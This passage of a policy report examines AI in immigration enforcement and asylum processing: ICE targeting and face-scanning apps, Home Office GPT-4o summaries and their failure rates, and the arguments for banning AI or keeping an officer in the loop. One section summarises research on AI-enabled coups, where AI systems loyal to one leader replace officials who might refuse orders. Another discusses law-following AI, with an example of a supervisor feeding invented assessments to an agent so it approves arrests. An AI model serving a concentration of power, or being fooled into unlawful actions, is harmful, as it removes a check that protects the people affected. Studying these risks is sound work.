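ICE describes its targeting software much more favourably than the Oregon witnesses did. Matthew Elliston told the May 2026 conference that the agency's current system, which Palantir powers, succeeds 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its previous, homegrown one. FedScoop, which reported his remarks, does not name the system, so it is unclear whether he meant Elite.

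Elliston defined success as an arrest, saying that when the system identifies a location, agents "walk out with somebody in handcuffs" four times out of five. Agents using the old system left without an arrest about seven times in ten, and each of those visits probably disturbed a household for nothing. If both figures are right, the improvement matters to the people at those addresses as well as to ICE.

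But a system could score 80% with leads that are "not accurate", because the "somebody" agents arrest need not be the person it named. Agents who visit a building where many immigrants live have a good chance of arresting someone, even if the information about the resident they came for is wrong. The Woodburn operation would apparently count as a success if a location from the system had prompted it, although ICE soon released the woman at the centre of the lawsuit.

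The share of visits in which agents arrested the person they were looking for on lawful grounds would be more informative than the 80% figure. ICE would also need to state whether the 80% covers every lead or only those that agents thought worth a visit, because if agents drop the weakest leads first, the rate partly measures their judgement. ICE credits its technology with helping agents to more than double their arrest goal for the 2025 fiscal year, and an agency that measures success by the number of arrests has little reason to look for mistaken ones. More than half of the nearly 45 AI uses that ICE lists appeared in the six months after July 2025.

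### Face scans on the street

With Mobile Fortify, an agent points a phone at someone's face and the app searches government databases for similar faces. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that those databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images and that agents have used the app while detaining American protesters. The app can also scan fingerprints. Kasubhai's opinion noted that only fingerprinting would have settled who M-J-M-A- was, but the reported searches in her case were of her face.

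The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, traditionally used face recognition in controlled settings such as ports of entry. At an airport desk, a traveller stands still in good light and hands over a passport, so the officer can compare the traveller's face with it. On a street, the light may be poor, the person may be frightened or turning away, and the agent may have only the app's result to rely on.

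Some people on the street do have documents, so an agent may have to choose between the documents and the match. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. He said an agent could follow the match even if the person had a US birth certificate. This is a politician's account of what officials told him, but if agents do work this way, they treat a match as stronger evidence than the Oregon court thought it could be, and a citizen has little chance of correcting a mistake on the spot.

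#### The lawsuit in Illinois

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over its immigration operation in the Chicago area. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges several practices, including face scans, roving patrols and warrantless arrests. The state alleges that agents have used Mobile Fortify to scan faces more than 100,000 times without consent or individual suspicion, including the faces of children who are US citizens, as Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* reports. It also alleges that DHS keeps all the data for 15 years, even for citizens. A 2023 DHS directive set department-wide requirements for face recognition, and Illinois argues that the department has since weakened such safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding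 biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*.

No court has decided whether those allegations are true. The judge dismissed the suit because the operation had largely subsided by the time the state and city filed it, and the threat of future misconduct was too speculative (Bott, 2026, *Judge Axes Illinois' Challenge To Immigration Crackdown*). The ruling came on November 30 and did not address whether the tactics were lawful, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal (2026, *伊州與芝城提告移民執法過當案 遭駁回*). Illinois and Chicago have until February 1, 2027 to file an amended complaint.

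Both suits sought to make agents record their reasons. Illinois and Chicago wanted agents to write down the basis for each question about immigration status and each warrantless arrest, and the Oregon injunction similarly requires reports on arrests. The Oregon plaintiffs included people ICE had arrested, and their suit was under way while arrests continued, but Illinois and Chicago sued after federal agents had shifted their attention to Minnesota. An enforcement campaign that moves between states can therefore end in one state before a court rules on the tools agents used there.

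#### Beyond ICE

Techdirt's strongly critical article *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reports that ICE wants to give Mobile Fortify, its face-recognition technology, to thousands of local police officers. Local officers stop people for speeding and broken tail lights, so a routine traffic stop could become an immigration check. In the North Dakota case, neighbouring departments treated the same match very differently, and such inconsistencies would become more common if thousands of officers in different departments used the technology.

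Records can also pass between agencies without the app. Court documents in a Maine lawsuit involving an ICE observer show how ICE's data on a person can feed into border screening by Customs and Border Protection, a separate agency (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). One agency's entry can therefore affect how another treats the person at an airport, even long after people have forgotten why the entry was made.

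### Two tools for asylum claims

The UK Home Office uses two AI tools on asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses the transcript of the claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the official who will decide the claim. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat-style tool that finds and summarises Home Office notes on conditions in the claimant's home country. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that both tools run on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but it obtained ministers' letters and official documents that nobody else had published.

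The Home Office tried out both tools in 2024, comparing officials who had a tool with officials who did not. It published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Asylum Case Summarisation | Asylum Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
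| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time officials spent reviewing transcripts, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Of the 37 minutes that APS saved, about 12 came before the interview and 25 while officials were writing the decision. Savings of that size would be valuable to a ministry with a long queue of claims, and would also help claimants, who wait without knowing whether they can stay.

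The evaluation found no change in decision quality with either tool. Reviewers sampled decisions from each group and upheld a similar proportion in both. For ACS, they attributed none of the faulty decisions to the summaries. But the evaluation doesn't give the sample size or the proportions upheld, so a reader can't tell how large a decline the reviewers could have missed.

In the ACS pilot, technical specialists read every summary before an official saw it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Officials handled those cases in the ordinary way. The finding on decision quality therefore applies only to summaries that had passed this check, and it can't show how officials would have decided if they had been given the faulty ones.

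The Home Office acknowledged several limitations. The pilots were small, and it had chosen the participating units because they were available, so they may not represent other units. The methods relied on officials logging information about their own cases. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the two ACS groups, but there were too few cases to test every characteristic for bias. The savings also did not show that either tool was worth its cost. The Home Office recommended close monitoring in the early stages of any rollout and a full evaluation afterwards.

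In a survey of 26 ACS users, 77% felt the tool helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. The sample was this small because the Home Office discarded the second phase's survey after only six replies. APS users reported that the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

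#### The checks after rollout

The Home Office gave all asylum decision-makers Asylum Policy Search (APS) from July 2025 and Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) from April 2026. Specialists no longer read every summary. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, citing a freedom-of-information disclosure, that they have checked 203 since the rollout, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed.

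The remaining 19 have no published explanation. Some may be summaries that a reviewer flagged but did not fail, because both failed and flagged summaries go to a second review. That review covered 56 summaries, 11 more than the 45 that failed. If all 56 came from the original 203, flags could explain 11 of the 19, leaving eight unexplained.

Only 30 of the 56 summaries failed again, so specialists evidently disagree about how bad a summary must be to fail. But even if only those 30 count as failures, the rate is about 15%, higher than the 9% in the pilot.

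The tests were different, though. In the pilot, missing information was enough to get a summary withdrawn. Now a summary fails only if the specialist finds it useless for getting to know the case or gives it a low mark for factual consistency. Specialists also mark relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low mark there can't fail it. A summary could omit a claimant's statement that soldiers came looking for him by name after he had fled, and still pass if it described everything else accurately. The 22% may therefore understate the share of summaries with a serious omission.

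Open Rights Group says specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries ACS produced between April and July. That share may rest on an estimated total, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS generated. Illingworth calculates a share of about three in a thousand by estimating the total as four times the Home Office's monthly average of 17,515 cases. He calls this his own arithmetic, and it assumes one summary per case. ACS became operational only on April 27, so the period to the end of July is closer to three months, which would raise the share to about 0.4%.

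A sample that small can still be used to estimate the overall failure rate. If the Home Office picked the 203 summaries at random, the true rate is probably between about 17% and 28%, however many summaries there were in total. But sampling protects only claimants whose summaries are in the sample. In the pilot, a specialist would have removed a bad summary before an official saw it, but officials will now see most bad summaries.

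Officials can report problems to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. That is very few given a failure rate of 22%. Officials may be correcting mistakes without reporting them, but it seems more likely that many go unnoticed, because officials have to compare the summary with the transcript to find them. The pilot version made that comparison harder by omitting page references, a deliberate choice to keep the tool simple.

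#### Reading everything in less time

Ministers reply that the caseworker is the safeguard. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), stated that officials can't use ACS to decide a claim and must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding. He added that regular quality reviews check whether officials considered every document submitted. According to Illingworth, these reviews cover the official's work but not the summary itself.

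This is hard to reconcile with the 23 minutes saved. That saving came out of the time spent reviewing transcripts, so an official who still reads all 50 pages must be reading them about a third faster. Illingworth concludes that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript.

Officials could use a summary of the transcript to save time without skipping evidence. A reader who knows the outline of a story can get through the full version more quickly, and some officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher on what the claim was about. An official who has already read the transcript may also use the summary to find their place when they come back to write the decision.

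However, careful checking may have used up the time saved in the pilot. Some interviewees said they saved very little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript its information came from. These may well have been the officials who went back to check. If so, the officials who saved the most time were those who checked the least, and the average saving of 23 minutes includes both those who checked carefully and those who did not.

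None of the 11 officials whom the Home Office interviewed about ACS felt that a summary had influenced their decision. But people are poor judges of what influences them, and an official who never learns what a summary left out cannot know that the omission affected the outcome. The Home Office could find out more by recording how long officials keep each transcript open, or by giving some officials test cases with a known omission in the summary and counting how many notice it.

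Officials must open the full country note before relying on an APS answer about it. Open Rights Group found no quality control for the text APS generates, while Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing the tool with the team that writes the country notes. Both may be right if the specialists test the tool in general but nobody checks the answers officials receive in live cases. A wrong answer from APS could do more damage than a bad summary, because many claims from the same country depend on the same facts, such as whether police there protect people from a particular gang.

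#### What the claimant knows

Claimants are best placed to spot an omission because they were at the interview and know what mattered. They may correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that one exists. Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August 2026 that asylum seekers are "not specifically told" that AI has played a part in considering their claim.

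Claimants' lawyers would also struggle to find this out from public sources. Neither tool is on the government's public register of the algorithms its departments use. The Home Office says development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. It has refused to publish the instructions it gives the model and has released its data protection assessments only with redactions. In a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, three barristers concluded in March 2026 that keeping claimants uninformed is likely to be unlawful, according to the immigration-law news service EIN. No court has ruled on the question.

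#### Copilot in the tribunal

If the Home Office refuses a claim, the claimant can usually appeal to an immigration judge, who looks at the case afresh and is the main outside check on the decision. Judges have now received training on a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant whose output for West Midlands Police included a football match that never happened. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, approved uses include outlining and summarising cases, but judges may not use it to analyse evidence. The backlog of asylum appeals has nearly doubled in a year, so judges have good reason to want help.

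Barristers and AI experts quoted in the article worry about judges drafting rulings with unreliable software. Summaries raise a subtler problem. Summarising evidence is hard to separate from analysing it, because whoever condenses a file must decide which evidence matters. If a Home Office summary and the judge's summary of the appeal papers both leave out the soldiers on page 38, the appeal may repeat the mistake it was supposed to correct. Two language models trained on similar text could plausibly omit the same kinds of detail.

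Copilot can also point out matters in the evidence and submissions that a decision fails to address. This seems a safer use because the judge reads the file and writes a draft before the software looks for gaps. Its suggestions may save a claimant's case, and the judge loses only a few minutes when one is mistaken. But checking for gaps saves much less reading time than a summary, so a tribunal with a growing backlog may be tempted to start with the summary.

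## The case for keeping AI out of these decisions

The best-known campaigns against AI in immigration stop short of demanding a complete ban. Open Rights Group's *Migrant Digital Justice* page asks supporters to write to their MPs for a ban on AI tools in asylum decisions, which would cover the Home Office's tools for summarising interviews and searching policy. For the immigration system as a whole, the group's *New report* (2026) asks only for strict regulation and no wider rollout. Alsherif and Deen (2026) want compulsory consultation with civil society before any future deployment in the asylum system, which implies that some deployments could go ahead.

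Campaigners in the EU also separated uses to ban from uses to regulate. Nearly 200 organisations signed a joint statement on the draft AI Act. They wanted bans on "lie detectors" that claim to read emotions, on software that picks out "suspicious" people by their appearance, and on facial recognition at borders and around detention centres (Statewatch, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act must protect people on the move*). They wanted the EU to classify more of the other migration systems as high-risk and apply transparency and oversight rules to them (Privacy International, *Joint statement*).

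The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, formed in February 2023, pressed for similar limits. Its *A dangerous precedent* (2024) condemns the final Act for giving police, migration and security authorities a separate set of rules. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, a member describes the coalition's aim as "a world where human mobility is met with care, not surveillance". This is partly an objection to border control itself and would still apply if clerks did the same work on paper. The four arguments below don't depend on that objection.

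*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues against one kind of system, predictive optimization, in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and someone makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition covers Durham Constabulary's reoffending tool, but not asylum summaries, fixed rules or face matching, which identifies who someone is now.

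The paper lists seven flaws and argues that no redesign can remove them. For example, a tool meant to predict crime instead predicts arrests, which also depend on where police look. A tool may also fail when used outside the places its data came from. One pre-trial tool is used in some US jurisdictions where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build it, so its risk thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

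Wang and colleagues studied eight systems, chosen for their impact and reach, and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in each one. Only one of the eight concerns criminal justice and none concerns immigration, so the results can't show that every such system fails. They conclude that these systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that whoever wants to use one must first justify it. They require a stronger justification when the decision-maker is a government, when the person has no alternative, when the consequences are severe and when the decision imposes a burden. A decision to detain someone meets all four conditions.

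### Reasons from someone answerable

1. Before the state arrests, detains or removes someone, it owes that person reasons, and somebody must answer for them.
2. A model's score describes how similar cases turned out, and nobody can call a model to account.
3. So the state should not arrest, detain or remove anyone on the strength of a model's output.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of harm for which nobody is answerable. A prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. Under US law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he couldn't sue the agent, because it is not a legal person, or the medical staff, because the agent deceived them. In this example the state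 is also immune. Legislators could close the gap by making the state liable for its software, so the example supports a change in liability law at least as well as it supports a ban.

A common reply is that officials also decide badly and without real reasons. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, at New York University, notes that immigration officials are often inexperienced and under pressure to get through many cases. People, not software, wrote the bare complaint against Christopher Gatlin and gave the pretext for the Oregon stop.

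But the Oregon agents had to testify, and much of what the public knows about the operation comes from their answers. A lawyer can cross-examine the people who bought the software or relied on it, but not a similarity score. Officials do often give poor reasons, but they can still be questioned about them.

The argument doesn't apply to every kind of automation. If software rejects a visa application because the passport expires within six months, the applicant can check that reason, and the officials who wrote the rule can answer for it. Automated approvals are also exempt, because people who get the visa they wanted don't need a justification. The argument does apply to the Border Patrol's traffic stops, because the reason given to the driver may leave out the prediction.

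### Context that never reaches the file

1. Few asylum seekers can prove persecution with documents, so a claim often depends on whether an official believes the claimant.
2. That judgement depends on context, and some of the context never enters the record.
3. Software has only the record to work from.
4. So software should neither judge credibility nor choose what the official reads.

Suppose a claimant can't say which month soldiers came to her house. This looks evasive in a transcript. An interviewer who asks one more question may learn that people in her village date events by the harvest.

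Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) makes a similar argument about the Home Office's tools. Summarising an interview leaves things out, and the policy search condenses country notes that are already summaries and are slow to update. The group expects this to harm people with unusual claims most. That is a plausible prediction from how the tools work, but the Home Office has not published which nationalities, languages or kinds of case produced the faulty summaries in its pilot.

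Decisions made without AI can lose context too. In Undark's *How AI May Reshape Humanitarian Decisions About Refugees*, the researcher Mona Hedaya describes a framework that aid agencies in Jordan use to compare refugee households by income, debt, health, housing and caring duties. The framework doesn't use AI, but agencies can easily miss hardship that fits none of its categories. Hedaya shares many of the campaigners' worries but does not want agencies to abandon digital systems. Officials can also misread people, and if software can't detect lies in a nervous face, an official may not do much better.

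An interviewer's main advantage over software is the chance to ask another question. An official who decides later from the transcript no longer has that chance and, like the software, has only the record to go on. The argument for keeping AI out is therefore strongest against automating the interview and weaker against software that helps an official decide from the record.

It also applies differently to two uses of automated translation. A claimant who receives a garbled appointment letter can ask someone what it means, and the mistake doesn't affect whether anyone believes her. But if software interprets at her interview and garbles an answer, the wrong answer enters the record that every later official and judge will read. A ban on automated refusals would not require a ban on machine-translated letters, but anyone who accepts this argument should worry about machine interpreters.

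### People who can least afford to contest an error

1. Every way of making decisions produces errors, so people need a way to contest them.
2. To contest a software error, a person has to know that software played a part, find out what it did, and have the time and help to challenge it.
3. People facing detention or removal often have none of these.
4. So authorities should not let software decide against them.

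Bell Ribeiro-Addy, a Labour MP who wrote a foreword to the study behind Open Rights Group's announcement, says the Home Office has not justified why people "with the least power, should bear the greatest risks".

Wang and colleagues explain that the problem is hard to fix cheaply because people need an explanation, access to the data about them and a way to get mistakes corrected. Providing these takes staff time, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. None of the eight systems they studied seemed to provide enough of them. To show the damage that can result, they cite the Dutch welfare scandal, in which an algorithm wrongly flagged about 30,000 parents for fraud. Many of those decisions were based on wrong data that the parents had no way to correct. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned.

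A supporter of automation can answer that the same people are harmed most by waiting. A claimant in a long queue may spend years unable to plan a life or bring her children to safety, and a detainee waits in a cell. Open Rights Group accepts that the asylum system needs both speed and accuracy. It would rather see the money spent on more and better-trained caseworkers, but people already in the queue would have to wait while those caseworkers were recruited and trained.

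Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP, responds in another foreword that "a quicker wrong decision is not an improvement". Open Rights Group adds that mistakes lead to appeals, so a faster first decision may only move the queue to the tribunal. That depends on how many extra wrong decisions the tools cause, which the Home Office's pilots did not establish.

The argument supports a ban, but not necessarily a permanent one. If the Home Office told claimants about the AI summaries, showed them the text and paid for a lawyer to check it, much of the objection to that tool would no longer apply. The argument also doesn't apply to automated grants, since an applicant who gets the visa has nothing to contest.

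### Officials who can refuse

1. A government acts through people, and some of them will refuse an unlawful order, expose it or resign.
2. That possibility restrains the leaders who give the orders.
3. Software has no such reluctance unless someone builds it in.
4. So a government that replaces its officials with software removes a restraint on its own power, and should not do so where it uses force.

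*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) develops this argument. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, and the paper describes human reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. A head of state who could replace those people with AI systems loyal to one person would no longer need their consent.

A shortage of staff also restrains governments. According to Forethought, governments often lack the people to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers selectively against opponents. This applies more directly to immigration enforcement than the scenarios about coups do. A law that allows the removal of millions of people has very different effects if an agency can trace all of them rather than thousands a month.

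The paper, published in early 2025, is about AI far more capable than the systems of that time, and about governments that have replaced much of their workforce with it. No police force or immigration authority described so far has done that. The argument is therefore weak against a face search or a translated letter, because a detective or caseworker can still refuse to act. It is strongest against letting software issue orders or carry them out. In between are systems that divide the work so finely that no official sees enough of it to object. For example, a local officer whom the Border Patrol asks to stop a car may never learn why.

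Human officials can restrain abuse even if they do so unreliably, because a few who refuse or testify may be enough to expose it. Critics can point out that obedient officials have carried out many abuses. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that US prisons, which humans staff, can be brutal and that the law restrains abuse there less than it should. In Oregon, ICE agents went along with what the judge called dragnets. Officials can also ignore orders that protect people, and the judge suspected that agents were ignoring ICE's January memo on warrantless arrests. Software given the same instruction might have blocked every arrest record that lacked an assessment of the risk of escape.

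#### Software that refuses

O'Keefe and colleagues propose AI agents designed to refuse illegal instructions, even from the people they work for. They call these agents *law-following AIs* and contrast them with "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get their bosses into trouble. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, under which someone who acts for another person keeps their own duty to obey the law.

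Older proposals for making AI follow the law required programmers to translate laws into code, but current language models can read statutes directly. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to exclude an AI agent from certain government jobs unless it can be shown to follow the law, much as people with felony convictions are generally excluded from the FBI. They also mention keeping AI agents out of government altogether, but take no strong position on it. The idea of law-following agents is still young, and the introduction to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, calls them only "plausibly desirable".

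A law-following agent might carry out a cruel but lawful order, whereas an official's conscience could lead them to resign over it. Laws written for people may also permit too much when software does the work, a problem that *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises about AI in general. An officer who checks the number plate of one parked car does little harm, but an agent that checks every parked car in a state each night creates a surveillance system. Forethought asks what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, or when it lacks the context to judge.

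That lack of context could defeat the safeguard in an ordinary case. Suppose a supervisor tells a law-following agent to authorise fifty warrantless arrests by noon, with no assessment of whether each person is likely to escape. The agent refuses, so the supervisor types in fifty invented assessments. The agent can see only the file, and it approves the arrests. An officer who had spent the morning outside the building might have known the assessments were false.

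## The case for AI that advises and an officer who decides

Most governments and police bodies that have stated a position let software find, sort, summarise and recommend, provided that an officer makes every decision that affects a person. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts that take some version of this view, and sorted them by how much human involvement they require. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 require that a person keep discretion, and seven require the person's part to be "meaningful", though none of the seven defines the word precisely.

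### The official wording

The UK Home Office says in its evaluation of the two asylum tools that they "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". The minister, Norris, told Parliament in April 2026 that AI does not decide asylum claims but provides "insightful information that further informs outcomes". These statements are not quite consistent, because working out what is in a file is part of deciding a claim, and the tools now do some of that work.

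British police leaders are just as firm that an officer should decide. In the National Police Chiefs' Council statement *Policing will always use Artificial Intelligence responsibly* (2024), Alex Murray, then the forces' national lead on AI and now interim director of PoliceAI, promised that crimes such as domestic abuse would always need a trained officer to "make the final decisions". The College of Policing's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) requires a person to decide with advice from AI, "aware of its risks and limitations". But the glossary in the College's *Introduction* to data-driven technologies defines human-in-the-loop as "combining machine and human intelligence to inform decision making", which a system could do without anyone approving anything.

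According to FedScoop, Matthew Elliston of ICE denied that software tells his agency whom to arrest and described a typical lead as "here's all the information about this person". An agent who believes the lead contains all the information has little reason to look for more.

Judges in England and Wales have the strictest instructions. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes them personally responsible for anything produced in their name and adds that they "must always read the underlying documents". They may use AI to summarise if they check the result. The guidance advises against using it for legal analysis, because public chatbots do not reason convincingly.

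Immigration judges can also have Copilot list the issues in dispute and put them into a decision template, according to Eastern Eye. Listing the issues comes close to analysis. If the list omits one, the template has no space for a finding on it, and the judge has to notice the omission.

Some critics accept the principle but object to how governments apply it. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* includes the comment that technology "can assist decision-making" as long as it does not undermine careful human judgement.

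### What the arrangement offers

A person remains answerable, which meets one of the main arguments for keeping AI out. In England and Wales, two people are answerable. According to the UK government, a chief officer decides whether a force uses a tool and answers for that choice to an elected police and crime commissioner. The officer who acts on the tool's output answers for the stop or arrest. Neither can pass the responsibility to PoliceAI, which will not make operational decisions or rule on whether using a tool is ethical. Nor can they pass it to outside reviewers, since the College of Policing's *Governance* page treats independent scrutiny as advisory.

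The arrangement also fits the existing appeal system. If a government adds a summary tool, an official still issues any asylum refusal, and a judge can still consider the claim afresh. If software refused the claim, someone would first have to decide whose reasons the refusal letter gave and who would defend them at a hearing.

Green describes a long-standing dilemma for officials who apply general policies to individuals. They have to treat everyone alike, yet also respond to each person's circumstances. Software is better suited to the first task and people to the second, so a combination might achieve both. Asylum decisions need more consistency. A Verfassungsblog article on algorithmic fairness notes that scholars have compared national asylum systems to a "refugee roulette". The article suggests that AI support could make outcomes less arbitrary, but warns that a model trained on past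 decisions may copy their biases. An officer can also add facts that no model has. The officer who stopped Callum, for example, saw that he was shorter than the person described.

#### Where the saved time goes

Officials who spend less time on clerical work have more time for difficult cases. The Home Office's caseworking system, Atlas, fills in decision notices and emails them automatically. Productivity on the student and skilled-worker routes has doubled and even trebled, according to Home Office Digital's *Transforming our caseworking system to improve outcomes for our users* (2025), which gives no figures to support this. In policing, the government estimates that software for redacting audio and video could save the equivalent of 550 full-time staff a year if every force in England and Wales adopted it. Redaction is easy to defend because blurring a bystander's face involves no decision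 about a suspect.

Savings on asylum claims are harder to judge. The two Home Office tools together might save an official about an hour per claim. But the Refugee Council, a charity, said earlier attempts to speed up claims had led to poor first decisions, more appeals and a bigger court backlog, according to The Star's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* (2025). EIN's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results* reported that appeals were taking nearly 50 weeks on average when the pilot results came out, so a claimant wrongly refused could wait almost a year for a judge to correct the mistake.

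#### Going back

If a tool fails, officials can go back to working without it, as long as their office still has enough people who know how to do the work. The Home Office did this on a small scale in its pilot, when specialists withdrew some summaries. An office that had trebled its output per caseworker and then cut its staff could not go back. Green also cites research showing that automating part of a job can erode the skills people need for the rest of it.

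### What the officer needs

All of these benefits except the clerical savings depend on an officer who can reach a different conclusion from the software and sometimes does. That officer needs the source material, enough time, the authority to disagree and no penalty for doing so.

Caseworkers have the transcripts, and ministers maintain that they read all the evidence. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires caseworkers to check the AI's output against the original. Both accounts can be correct, because reading a transcript and checking a summary against it are different tasks. An official could read the transcript on Monday and write the decision from the summary on Thursday without ever comparing the two.

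Decision-makers are short of time. Immigration judges must deliver decisions within two weeks of a hearing, and Eastern Eye put the backlog at 104,400 appeals. Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* warns that officials who have both time targets and AI summaries may not engage enough with the material. It also says that writing a summary helps officials order their thoughts. If so, the tool saves time partly by reducing how long they think about the claim.

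Formal authority is the easiest of the four to provide, and most officers already have it. Their ability to use it depends partly on understanding the tool well enough to know when to doubt it. According to Norris, the Home Office had no standard operating procedure for its policy search tool in April 2026.

Penalties for disagreeing can be small and unintended. Green mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval whenever staff override an algorithm. The rule discourages careless overrides, but it also makes agreement the quickest way to clear a file, as it was for Nodira's caseworker. An office could remove the imbalance by asking for written reasons whether the official agrees or disagrees. Other pressures have nothing to do with software. The ICE team in Oregon had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which gave it good reason not to drop a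 weak lead.

### Green's objection

Green thinks policymakers have not tested the assumption behind these policies, that people can reliably oversee algorithms. He argues that most research suggests they cannot (a later section covers the experiments). If he is right, a policy that relies on human oversight will fail, and it will also make a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. When the tool causes harm, the person nearest to the decision will get the blame.

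Green's example of false reassurance is a 2016 case, *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges at sentencing consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings to accompany the scores and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

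That dilemma is less serious for a summary, which can be useful just by saving time. But the Home Office still comes close to it when it reassures people that officials did not feel influenced by the tools, while its minister tells Parliament that the technology informs outcomes.

Green illustrates the shifting of blame with a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a face recognition system misidentified him. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the people who had used it. The chief told a television interviewer that "what failed was a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. He had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, which means officers must reject 24 false matches for every true one they accept. Green agrees that the officers could have investigated Williams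 more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose the system.

Senior officers can also be held to account. After the Copilot error at West Midlands Police, the chief constable himself had to answer to a parliamentary committee. The British rule that makes chief officers responsible for adopting a tool addresses part of Green's complaint, at least if it is enforced after ordinary wrongful arrests as well as national scandals.

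Green also argues that better oversight can't fix a tool that violates people's rights even when it works, and that a careful officer only makes such a tool easier to defend. He considers police face recognition one of these tools and wants governments to ban it. He doesn't call for banning all algorithms, but he also opposes letting them run without human involvement.

### Proof before use

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm in a high-stakes decision would first have to justify it in writing. If the use was not one that governments should ban outright, the agency would ask how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. Trust would require rigorous tests on the task itself and openness about the code and training data, with a higher standard where errors cost more. The two answers lead to different defaults:

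| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or wholly automated | Mostly or wholly human, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or wholly human, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | Wholly human |

AI advice to an officer is not the right compromise for every task in the grid. Checking a passport's expiry date belongs in the top left, where too much human involvement could make decisions worse. Judging whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth belongs on the right, where people decide alone unless there is evidence that the tool helps them.

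The agency would then have to show that people can oversee the tool. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would have to approve the written justification before the tool was used in live cases. Green models this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

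The Home Office's pilots were a partial attempt at such proof, but they did not test whether officials notice mistakes, because specialists had already removed the faulty summaries.

Green's plan would be hard to apply to asylum cases, because he wants evidence that a tool improves decisions and there is rarely a known right answer to measure against. Researchers can deliberately leave a fact out of a summary and count how many officials notice, but it is much harder to establish that officials then believe the right people. Public approval also doesn't guarantee compliance. A New Orleans ordinance required a supervisor's approval for face searches, but officers still received automatic alerts on their phones for about two years. Small police forces could not afford the experiments, though PoliceAI could run them once for everyone. The government says its new laboratory tests and benchmarks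 models, so the laboratory would also need to test the officers who use them.

### Training, source links and sampling

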